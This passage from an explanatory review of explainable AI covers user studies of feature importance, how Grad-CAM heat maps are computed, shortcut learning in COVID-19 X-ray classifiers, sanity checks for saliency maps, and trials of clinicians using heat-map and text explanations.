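| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

More faithful maps helped, but unevenly. Performance dropped clearly when faithfulness fell from 85 to 70 per cent, but negligibly from 70 to 55. The researchers suspect that below some threshold a map is too inaccurate for anyone to find the pattern with it. The advantage of 100 per cent over 85 could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 15 points.

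This is a problem for anyone who chooses between explanation methods because one has a slightly higher faithfulness score. The difference may be too small for readers to benefit from, or both methods may score below the threshold. It is also unclear where real methods would fall on this scale, since their scores depend on which test is used.

During practice, only the group with fully correct maps predicted better than chance, which it was doing by the seventh curve. People can therefore learn something about a model quickly from faithful feature importance, at least when the pattern is simple. Some people needed help with the format. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 described only the heat map, for instance by saying that the AI focused on the hot areas.

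People's ratings were a poor guide to how much they had learned. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with correct predictions when the maps were fully correct, and hardly at all otherwise. A company relying on user ratings would therefore learn the least from them when its explanations were bad.

### Trust without understanding

In psychology, the **illusion of explanatory depth** is people's tendency to believe they understand something far better than they do. For example, someone may be sure they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. According to Xuan and colleagues, Chromik and colleagues (2021) found this illusion among people reading feature importance for single predictions. Readers overestimated what they had learned and drew conclusions about the whole model from explanations of individual cases.

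In a small study, Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that empty explanations, which look like reasons but give no useful information, could produce about as much self-reported trust as real ones. The scrambled charts are a harder test of this effect, because their content was wrong and the readers had relevant experience. The wrong labels reduced those readers' confidence in the model but made no detectable difference to whether they would put it into use.

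In an August 2026 experiment, reported in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested the effect of adding AI-written text to charts. They showed 128 people seven charts, including SHAP plots, a LIME chart and a heat map of a circuit board. Everyone saw each chart both on its own and with an explanation by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of how to read the chart and what it meant in that case.

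The text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. The increases were largest for people who seldom used explanation tools, and understanding rose most for the two charts people had found hardest to follow. An earlier version with 63 other people and an older language model had similar results.

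These are measures of perception. Participants didn't have to predict the model's output, find an error or answer a question about the chart, so the experiment can't show whether the text improved their understanding. Truss and colleagues accept that the text may have created an illusion of understanding, and recommend comprehension checks and tests of reliance where the stakes are high.

They also found that trust rose mainly among people who felt they understood more, which is reassuring only if they were right. But the researchers had also instructed the language model to mention relevant improvements in accuracy, so the text did more than explain the chart. For the circuit board, it said that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. A reader could reasonably trust the system more after reading that, even without understanding the heat map.

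Repeating the experiment with questions like those of Xuan and colleagues could settle the question. A good text would warn readers that the bars don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, so more of them would correctly answer questions about what the plot leaves out, whereas a merely fluent text would raise only the ratings.

### Where importance scores have helped

Some studies have found that explanations of this kind help people do better on tests of understanding. Xuan and colleagues describe an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2019) on a university admissions algorithm. People who could see its inner workings, in a form similar to feature importance, became better at identifying how each input affected the result and at predicting the algorithm's output. They didn't feel they understood it any better, which is the opposite of the illusion of understanding.

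Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, combined data from two of their earlier experiments. In one, 146 people approved or rejected loan applications, and in the other, 96 people screened job candidates. All of them saw an AI's recommendation and its confidence level. Some also saw how much each input had contributed to the recommendation, while others saw an explanation centred on the model's logic, which for loans was an anchor rule.

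When the AI was right, seeing feature importance multiplied people's odds of deciding correctly by 1.46, which would raise a success rate of 50 per cent to about 59 per cent. High stated confidence from the AI had a larger effect, multiplying the odds by 2.8, which would raise 50 per cent to about 74 per cent.

Feature importance may have helped people recognise good advice, or it may just have made all advice more persuasive. When the AI was wrong, the results were mixed. Cau and Spano used a questionnaire to divide participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Among those who enjoy it less, people shown feature importance seemed to copy the AI's mistakes less often than people who weren't. The opposite seemed true of those who enjoy it more, perhaps because they used the details to convince themselves that the AI was right.

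This reversal is based on 133 decisions and is only just statistically significant, so it needs to be replicated before anyone designs a system around it. It also covers only mistakes the AI made with low confidence. Confident mistakes are more dangerous, given how strongly people responded to the AI's confidence.

The combined analysis left out people who saw no explanation, so it can't show that feature importance is better than AI-only support. In the original loan experiment, users were familiar with feature importance, but it didn't significantly improve their performance. Counterfactuals improved accuracy when the AI was right, although people rated them as harder to understand.

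## Heat maps on chest X-rays

Researchers have published many saliency maps of medical scans, but most AI products sold to American hospitals offer no explanation.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared 104 AI products for interpreting medical images between January 2016 and October 2023. Of these, 59 per cent were triage tools, which flag suspicious scans so that a doctor reads them sooner, but don't mark the image or explain the flag. Another 19 per cent mark possible lesions, and most of the rest attach a score or category to a lesion or a whole scan. Products that offered something like an explanation usually showed a location, drawn as a box or a heat map. These figures combine boxes and heat maps, so the share with heat maps is unknown, but it can't exceed 41 per cent. Five products described the lesion in words such as "round", five gave measurements, one showed similar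 past cases, and none gave a counterfactual.

The law doesn't require much more. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, the FDA's principles on transparency aren't binding. In the European Union, the AI Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision doesn't apply to medical devices. Starting on 2 August 2028, the Act will require makers of high-risk devices to ensure that users can interpret the output.

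### Boxes and heat maps

A detector's box is different from a heat map, although the two can look equally explanatory on a screen. Companies typically build a detector by training a model on scans in which radiologists have outlined the lesions. The box is the model's prediction of where a lesion is. It is correct if there is a lesion there, but it doesn't explain why the model drew it in that place.

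A classifier learns only from labels for whole images, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", which don't show where the pneumonia is. A saliency method then estimates which parts of the image led to the classifier's answer. If the heat map highlights the patient's shoulder, a doctor can't tell from the map whether the fault is in the classifier or in the map. The classifier may have used the shoulder, in which case the map is faithful, or it may have used the lungs, in which case the map is wrong.

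### How Grad-CAM works

**Grad-CAM** is one of the most common heat-map methods in radiology. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it for convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to larger structures. Each filter produces a **feature map**, a grid of numbers that shows how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are most meaningful and the grid still preserves their positions.

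The method first calculates the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell, which is how quickly the score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. The average gradient over a feature map becomes that map's weight:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *y* is the score for the class, say pneumonia, *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the number in row *i* and column *j* of feature map *k*, and *Z* is the number of cells. The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps with negative values set to zero:

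heat map = max(0, Σ αₖ*A*ₖ)

Suppose a tiny network has two 2×2 feature maps. The first responds to cloudy patches and the second to clear lung.

| Part of the image | Map 1 | Gradient | Map 2 | Gradient | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.4 | 2 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0.6 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
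| Bottom right | 0 | 0.2 | 4 | −0.4 | −1.0 | 0 |
| **Average gradient** | | **0.5** | | **−0.25** | | |

The weights are 0.5 and −0.25. In the bottom left, for example, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray, blending between cells, and colours it. The top left is red, the bottom left has a faint warm colour, and the right side is blank.

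Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they want to show only what supports the class, and negative areas often belong to some other class. As a result, the bottom right in the example looks the same on the finished map as an area that made no difference, even though it was evidence against pneumonia.

Simpler methods include plain gradient maps and occlusion. A gradient map shows how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, which gives fine but noisy detail. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. This tests the model directly but requires running it once for every patch, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* applied occlusion to lung cancer screening and found the computing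 time manageable because there were only 20 images.

### Classifiers that read the wrong part of the X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported that AI could detect the disease accurately from chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in a journal in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used saliency maps to find out how.

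DeGrave and colleagues noticed that many of these systems had learned from two separate collections, one of X-rays from people with COVID-19 and the other of X-rays from people without it. In the version they rebuilt, the positive set was 408 images from scientific articles and websites, and the negative set was about 112,000 images from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as the style of lettering, would therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly. Researchers call such a pattern a **shortcut**.

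DeGrave and colleagues trained networks the same way as the earlier groups. The networks did well on new images from the same two collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. To see why, the researchers made saliency maps with Expected Gradients. This method gradually blends a reference image into the patient's X-ray, adds up the gradients along the way, and averages the result over many reference images.

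The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm, and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right. In one X-ray of a patient with COVID-19, the brightest areas were the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

The researchers then tested the features the maps had highlighted. They swapped the left-right markers between two X-rays, one from each collection. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient who had it and rose about a millionfold for the patient who didn't. Each change was larger than those from at least 996 of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders up to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to be in the positive collection, multiplied the odds by about 700.

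This is a success for saliency maps, although other evidence contributed. The drop in performance on Spanish X-rays had already shown that something was wrong. Averaging all the images in each collection also revealed, without any explanation method, different markers and borders that a network could have used. The maps pointed to what these networks probably did use, which an average can't show, and the swaps confirmed it.

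Testing a network at another hospital can also fail to reveal a shortcut. In the Spanish data too, patients with COVID-19 were positioned differently from those without it, so a network that relied on position would keep some of its accuracy there. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly elsewhere, even though the positive and negative images came from the same region.

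### Where, but not what or why

A letter in the corner of an X-ray is easy to recognise as a shortcut, because no symptom could appear there. Many shortcuts are harder to recognise because they overlap with the disease. For example, some models for detecting a collapsed lung have learned to recognise the drain that doctors insert to treat it. These models do well on patients who already have a drain but may miss those who still need one. A heat map centred on the affected side of the chest could cover both the drain and the collapsed lung, so a radiologist would probably find it reassuring even if the model was relying on the drain.

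A heat map shows a location but not which property of that location mattered, which could be the texture, the shape, the brightness or an object lying across it. It also doesn't show why that property counts towards the diagnosis. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes the same difficulty with surgical staples and pen marks on skin, and warns that doctors may infer a medical mechanism from a mere correlation.

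The map's low resolution makes this worse. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last feature maps had 14 by 14 cells. If an X-ray covers 35 centimetres of a patient's body from side to side, each cell is 2.5 centimetres wide, and a one-centimetre nodule takes up less than a fifth of its area. Enlarging the map smooths its colours, which makes it look more precise than the calculation behind it.

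*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* compared Grad-CAM with a finer gradient method on correct predictions for COVID-19 patients in Leeds. The Grad-CAM maps consistently highlighted medically relevant areas, mainly the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. The finer maps highlighted similar areas, but also heart monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations, which a reader with only the Grad-CAM maps could easily have missed.

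Maps for two different diagnoses can also look alike. Plain gradient methods are known for this. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that the gradient maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the animal named. But two lung diseases may affect the same part of the chest, and Grad-CAM builds the map for each class from the same feature maps. If a second disease in the small example had weights of 0.4 and −0.1, its heat map would be 1.6 in the top left, 0.6 in the bottom left and blank on the right. The map could hardly help a doctor who wanted to know why the network chose one disease over the other.

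### Testing whether a map depends on the model

These limits would apply even to a perfectly faithful map, and radiology researchers have seldom checked whether their maps are faithful. The 2026 review describes a survey of 490 deep learning studies in radiology published between January 2016 and January 2021. Of these, 179 included explanations, and only one study formally measured their quality.

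Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps by replacing a trained network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. They recomputed the map after each step. If the map stays the same as the weights become random, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

A second test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels. The network could memorise the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it does not reflect how images relate to those labels.

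Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests. **Guided backpropagation**, a version of the gradient method that produces sharper and more attractive pictures by discarding negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed even when every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together to get a sharper heat map, also failed. Other methods had mixed results. With Integrated Gradients, which resembles Expected Gradients but uses a single reference image, the outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network was random, although the plus and minus signs of the scores were scrambled.

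Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines in any picture without using a classifier. Its output looked very much like that of guided backpropagation. People find such pictures convincing because they expect the evidence to be at the object's outline.

Other researchers still use the tests to screen methods. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* applied the shuffled-label test to seven methods on eye images used to detect glaucoma, and discarded guided backpropagation and one other method. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used random weights to check the maps built into a new type of network. The maps changed a great deal, as they should.

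### Objections to the random-weights test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the original images made the test misleading. Some showed a handwritten digit on a blank background. A trained network should rely on the digit, but one with random weights will also respond to it because the picture contains nothing else. Similar maps from the two networks may therefore both be correct.

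To get round this, Yona and Greenfeld joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation then passed the test, because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should use a map that doesn't depend on the model. But they argue that the test can fail a method because of the images, and that with better images it may pass nearly every method.

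Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. One is that noise does well. A common way to measure the similarity of two maps multiplies two terms, one of which is

(2σ₁₂ + *k*) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + *k*)

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ₁₂ is their covariance, and *k* is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random dots have a covariance of zero. If each variance is 1 and *k* is 0.01, the term is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. The maps count as almost completely different, which is a perfect result on the test, although neither contains any information. Gradient maps are noisy, so some of their success may come from this.

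The other problem is that replacing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a stretch of plain grass, the layers above them can't either. A faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after the replacement, so the two maps should partly agree. This argument doesn't explain why guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same when every layer was random, but Yona and Greenfeld's argument does.

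Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by occlusion, blurring parts of the image to see whether the prediction changed as expected from the maps. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, although it had ranked below them on the random-weights test.

The test is therefore useful for casting doubt on a method but a poor way to rank methods. For Grad-CAM, passing the test rules out the worst possibility, that the map is merely a drawing of the X-ray, but doesn't show that any particular map is accurate.

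### Heat maps compared with radiologists

Another approach is to check whether the map highlights the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven methods on ten findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, and devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference answer. Three others outlined the same findings independently to show how well a human expert would match it.

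The researchers used two measures. One was **intersection over union**, the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. If each outline covers 100 squares and they share 50, the result is 50/150, or 0.33. The other was the **hit rate**, how often the brightest point of the map falls inside the reference outline. The two measures can give conflicting results. In one X-ray with fluid around the lung, the intersection over union was only 0.078, but the brightest point was a hit.

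Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but all seven did worse than the radiologists. In the July 2022 preprint, Grad-CAM's hit rate was on average 29 per cent lower than the radiologists', and its overlap was 27 per cent lower. The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as expected from a coarse grid. For lung lesions, the hit rate was 66 per cent lower.

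The comparison used only X-rays in which the network had correctly found the condition, so missed disease doesn't explain this result. The network detected tubes and other devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the brightest point on the map fell on the device only 36 per cent of the time. Grad-CAM may be too coarse to locate a thin tube, or the network may have recognised these patients by something else, which the map correctly highlighted. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations.

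The benchmark measures agreement with experts, so it tests the plausibility of a heat map rather than its faithfulness to the model. A faithful map of DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 networks would have scored badly because it would have shown the networks relying on features other than signs of disease. The result still matters for anyone who uses a heat map to locate disease, since a detector trained on outlines does this better.

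The radiologists weren't a perfect standard either. For consolidation, where part of the lung fills with fluid or other material, Grad-CAM's overlap with the reference was 56 per cent higher than the radiologists'. Experts can agree that a patient has consolidation but disagree about its exact boundaries.

Grad-CAM located findings better when the network was more confident. Doctors are therefore likely to get the least accurate maps in doubtful cases, where an explanation would be most useful. Results are no better for mammograms, for which the 2026 review cites hit rates of 0.41 for Grad-CAM and 0.30 and 0.35 for two of its variants.

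### Which question the map answers

Some maps may disagree because nobody has specified which question they should answer. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), presented at the AAAI conference on AI in January 2026, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues sort the possible questions in two ways. A question can be about one answer alone ("Why a husky?") or about a contrast ("Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?"). It can also concern a narrow class, such as huskies, or a broad group, such as dogs. For an X-ray, "Why pneumonia?", "Why pneumonia and not fluid around the lungs?" and "Why abnormal?" could each need a different map. Most methods address only questions like the first, whatever the doctor wanted to know.

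Elisha and colleagues propose four measures of faithfulness for the neglected questions. One is for a map that is meant to show why a network prefers class *B* to class *A*:

score = AUCₚ [ *f*ₐ(*x*ₚ) − *f*ᵦ(*x*ₚ) ]

Here *x*ₚ is the image after the researchers black out the share *p* of pixels that the map ranks highest, and *f*ₐ and *f*ᵦ are the network's probabilities for *A* and *B*. AUC is the area under the curve as *p* increases from 10 to 90 per cent. Suppose a network gives fluid a probability of 0.6 and pneumonia 0.3. If blacking out the top tenth of the pixels changes these to 0.3 and 0.5, the map has highlighted pixels that favoured fluid, and the difference at that step is +0.2. If the probabilities don't change, the difference stays at −0.3.

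They tested ten methods on everyday photographs, adapting some to answer the new questions. This table shows the scores on the measure above for one collection of photographs, COCO, and two of the four networks. Higher scores are better.

| Convolutional network (ConvNeXt) | Score | Vision transformer (ViT-B) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 25.2 | Iterated Integrated Attributions | 19.7 |
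| Grad-CAM | 22.5 | Transformer Attribution | 17.8 |
| Score-CAM | 22.2 | Generic Attention Explainability | 17.6 |
| SHAP | 16.5 | Attention Rollout | 14.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.7 | Grad-CAM | 12.6 |

Grad-CAM ranked second on the convolutional network and last on the transformer, a newer design that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. Grad-CAM may therefore work less well after a hospital replaces a convolutional network with a transformer.

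The winning method's result calls for more caution, because three of the four researchers helped invent the method. When it came only third among the methods for convolutional networks on an older measure of contrast, they took this as a sign that the older measure was faulty. They may be right, but the argument is circular unless there is evidence other than the method's own reputation for which measure is right. Blacking out pixels also creates images unlike any the network has seen, although the researchers report similar trends with blur or noise instead.

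Knowing which question each method addresses is more useful than ranking the methods. A doctor choosing between two diagnoses needs a contrastive map, which standard Grad-CAM doesn't provide. If two methods disagree about the same scan, with one highlighting a mass and the other the edge of the image, the 2026 review advises doctors not to pick the map that matches their own reading. The map they reject might show that the model relied on a shortcut.

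## Tests of clinicians and other users shown heat maps

The researchers who found that COVID-19 networks relied on letters and shoulders in X-rays had time to study many heat maps, and they could alter the X-rays to test their suspicions. A doctor usually has only a few minutes to consider one patient. When the model is wrong, a heat map protects the patient only if the doctor notices something odd in the map and rejects the model's advice.

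### A biased model of respiratory failure

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians would do this. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition).

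The clinicians saw two of the patients without AI, as a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. For three of these six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The study randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and the other 231 to see the predictions alone.

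Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The table shows their accuracy with each model and the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 76% (+2.9) | 77% (+4.4) |
| Biased model | 62% (−11.3) | 64% (−9.1) |

The heat maps did not protect clinicians from the biased model. The 2.3-point difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 3 points worse to 7 points better. Even a 7-point benefit would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

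About two thirds of the 4.4-point gain with the standard model appeared without heat maps, so the gain is mostly evidence that a good prediction helps.

Radiologists might have recognised more of the suspicious maps, because they read more X-rays than hospital clinicians do. But many people who use such software in hospitals aren't radiologists either.

### Marked regions and typical cases

Another experiment, in 2022, compared two ways of explaining the same advice to 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Each doctor read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right about six of them. One group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the advice. The other saw the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the condition the AI had named.

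| | Marked regions | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 93% | 85% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 24% | 26% |
| Time spent considering the advice | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |

Marked regions clearly helped doctors accept correct advice. When the AI was wrong, the difference was small and inconclusive, because only a quarter of the readings involved wrong advice. The difference also varied from one X-ray to another. When the AI reported pneumonia on a normal X-ray, 11 of the 28 doctors who saw a typical case got the right answer, compared with 6 of the 28 who saw a box around the marked region. When the AI mistook a broken rib for a lung nodule, 6 of the 27 doctors who saw a box got the right answer, compared with 2 of the 31 who saw a typical case.

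When the AI was wrong, about three in four doctors in both groups were too. Some would have been wrong anyway, but the experiment can't show how many because nobody read the X-rays unaided. Overall, doctors who saw boxes were right about 75.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 75 per cent they would have scored by copying the AI.

Doctors also agreed with the advice faster when they saw boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. This suggests that the boxes led them to check the advice less, which is harmless when the AI is right. The doctors didn't notice this effect. The two groups gave similar ratings for the usefulness of the advice and for their confidence in their own diagnoses, so the researchers would have found no difference with a questionnaire alone.

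The benefit of boxes when the AI was right also depended on expertise. Doctors who weren't radiologists benefited only when the stated confidence was high, and radiologists only when it was low. This is hard to interpret because the researchers drew tighter boxes for high-confidence advice, so the doctors may have been responding to the tightness of the boxes, the stated confidence or both.

Three radiologists prepared all the explanations by hand, which probably made the boxes more accurate than a real heat map. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) excluded simulated systems from its 82 studies because real methods have limitations that hand-made explanations can hide.

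### Heat maps, text or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) used a real model with real faults. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each person judged 80 X-rays, 20 with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with the suggestion and a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with the suggestion and a written explanation, and 20 with all three. A model trained on sentences from radiology reports wrote the explanations, so they read like a colleague's notes on where a finding was and how severe it was. The AI's suggestions were right 70 per cent of the time.

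Three expert radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. This is different from faithfulness, because a heat map that highlighted a real patch of fluid would get a good rating even if the model had ignored the fluid. An explanation can also be medically correct when the AI's conclusion is wrong, such as when the text accurately describes a cloudy area but names the wrong cause.

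Averaged over all the cases, the four conditions produced no significant differences in accuracy. The averages hid several effects that partly cancelled out.

When the AI was wrong, people shown only text explanations were 6.2 points less accurate than those shown only heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those shown both. Text was most harmful when it was medically sound but supported a wrong suggestion. People were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation.

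When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people did 6.6 points better with text alone than with heat maps alone, and 5.7 points better than with both. Bad text was less likely than a bad heat map to put people off a correct suggestion. Overall, people agreed with the AI 67.3 per cent of the time with text alone and 63.8 per cent on average in the other conditions. Neither figure is excessive for an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, but people shown text also agreed with wrong suggestions.

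Heat maps helped most when combined with text, and only when good explanations accompanied correct advice and poor explanations accompanied wrong advice. In that case, people who saw both text and heat maps were more accurate than people who saw no explanation (by 6.3 points), only text (7.1 points) or only heat maps (4.5 points). When the quality of the explanation didn't match that of the advice, heat maps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points.

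A doctor can't know in advance whether the quality of an explanation matches the quality of the advice. In this study, wrong suggestions generally came with worse explanations, so a strange heat map was some evidence of a mistake. A hospital would need to check that this pattern holds for its own software before teaching doctors to rely on the pattern. The explanations also raised the average time per X-ray, from 36 seconds with no explanation to 43 seconds with both forms.

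The participants' preferences were a poor guide to safety. On average, they ranked text first and heat maps last, below no explanation. They also thought the AI with heat maps was 17 per cent less accurate than the AI with text, although the same classifier made the predictions in every condition. People in the experiment on plates of food also put more trust in the explanation that left them more exposed to the AI's mistakes.

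*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports a 2026 experiment in which radiologists did best when a language model gave step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, although a familiar format to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

The difference between professionals and lay people may be larger. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes an August 2026 study of skin disease by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere. People saw the AI's prediction and confidence alone, or with heat maps, similar images or text from a language model. Every type of explanation made lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Text raised their confidence even when the AI was wrong, and they often found vague reasons more convincing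 than specific ones. Clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice and did best with no explanation. Some of this contrast may come from the tasks, because lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous while clinicians listed possible diagnoses.

### Good advice that doctors ignore

Doctors can also err by rejecting correct advice, which researchers call under-reliance. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial on brain scans in which under-reliance did more harm than accepting wrong advice. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026.

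The 125 participants, from 10 countries, were 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers, including medical trainees. They looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 scans. Everyone read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time.

Annotations reduced under-reliance on the AI and improved performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI, which would raise an accuracy of 80 per cent to 88 per cent. This advice didn't save a significant amount of time.

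That figure combines the benefits of the prediction and the annotations, and covers only cases in which the AI was right. It doesn't show how persuasive the annotations are when the AI reports bleeding that isn't there.

The finding that under-reliance does more harm also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a doctor rejects 15 per cent of correct advice and follows half of the incorrect advice. On 50 scans with this AI, she rejects correct advice 6 times and follows incorrect advice 5 times. If the AI were right only half the time, she would reject correct advice about 4 times and follow incorrect advice about 12 times. As AI improves, under-reliance will account for more of the remaining mistakes, even if doctors are still bad at spotting wrong advice.

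*Calibrating Reliance* found a similar pattern beyond brain scans, among more than 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee scans and heart traces. They gave their own judgement before they saw the AI's. The advice raised their accuracy by only 2 points on average. They wrongly ignored it more often than they wrongly followed it, and ignoring it did more harm.

It is less clear whether a heat map would help with this. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw heat maps from SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradient maps over many slightly noisy copies of the image. Only the prediction made a significant difference.

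The annotations may have worked better because they pointed to the bleeding itself, which a doctor can check by looking. A SmoothGrad map shows which pixels influenced the classifier, and these may not look like anything recognizable. Experience also matters, as Morton shows in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, which reports an earlier X-ray experiment led by Gaube. Annotations significantly improved the accuracy of doctors who weren't radiologists. Radiologists' slight improvement wasn't significant, although they became more confident.

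### Trust, understanding and mathematical scores

Outside medicine, researchers have tested whether people can use heat maps to judge the model itself, which is closer to what a developer or buyer needs to do.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, recruited 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each person saw heat maps from one of three methods: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME, which highlights whole patches of an image. In each of 12 rounds, participants looked at three photographs from one class, such as a type of animal, with their heat maps, and estimated what percentage of that class the network classified correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs from the class the network would get right, a task similar to a forward simulation test.

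The researchers also calculated seven mathematical scores for each method. Three measured faithfulness, and the others measured simplicity, stability and whether the map fell on the object.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the network, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Average error in estimating its accuracy | 18 points | 20 points | 21 points |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
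| Best on how many mathematical scores | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Users' trust gave no reason to prefer any of the methods. Guided backpropagation had the best mathematical scores, but its maps had barely changed when other researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers. People understood the network best with Grad-CAM, although its advantage over guided backpropagation was small and, for single photographs, not significant.

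The best method differed even among the faithfulness scores. Guided backpropagation did best on deletion, the test that blacks out the most important pixels first. Grad-CAM did best on insertion, which starts from a blurred image, restores the most important pixels first and records how fast the confidence rises.

Kares and colleagues also checked whether people estimated the network's accuracy better in rounds where the maps had better scores. Better deletion scores went with better estimates, at least for guided backpropagation and LIME, but better results on several other scores went with worse estimates. These comparisons show that a good score can't replace a test on people. They cover only 12 classes of photographs, so they can't establish which score developers should use. The experiment had no group without heat maps, so it can't show whether even Grad-CAM was better than no heat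 map.

### An ideal map that did not clearly help

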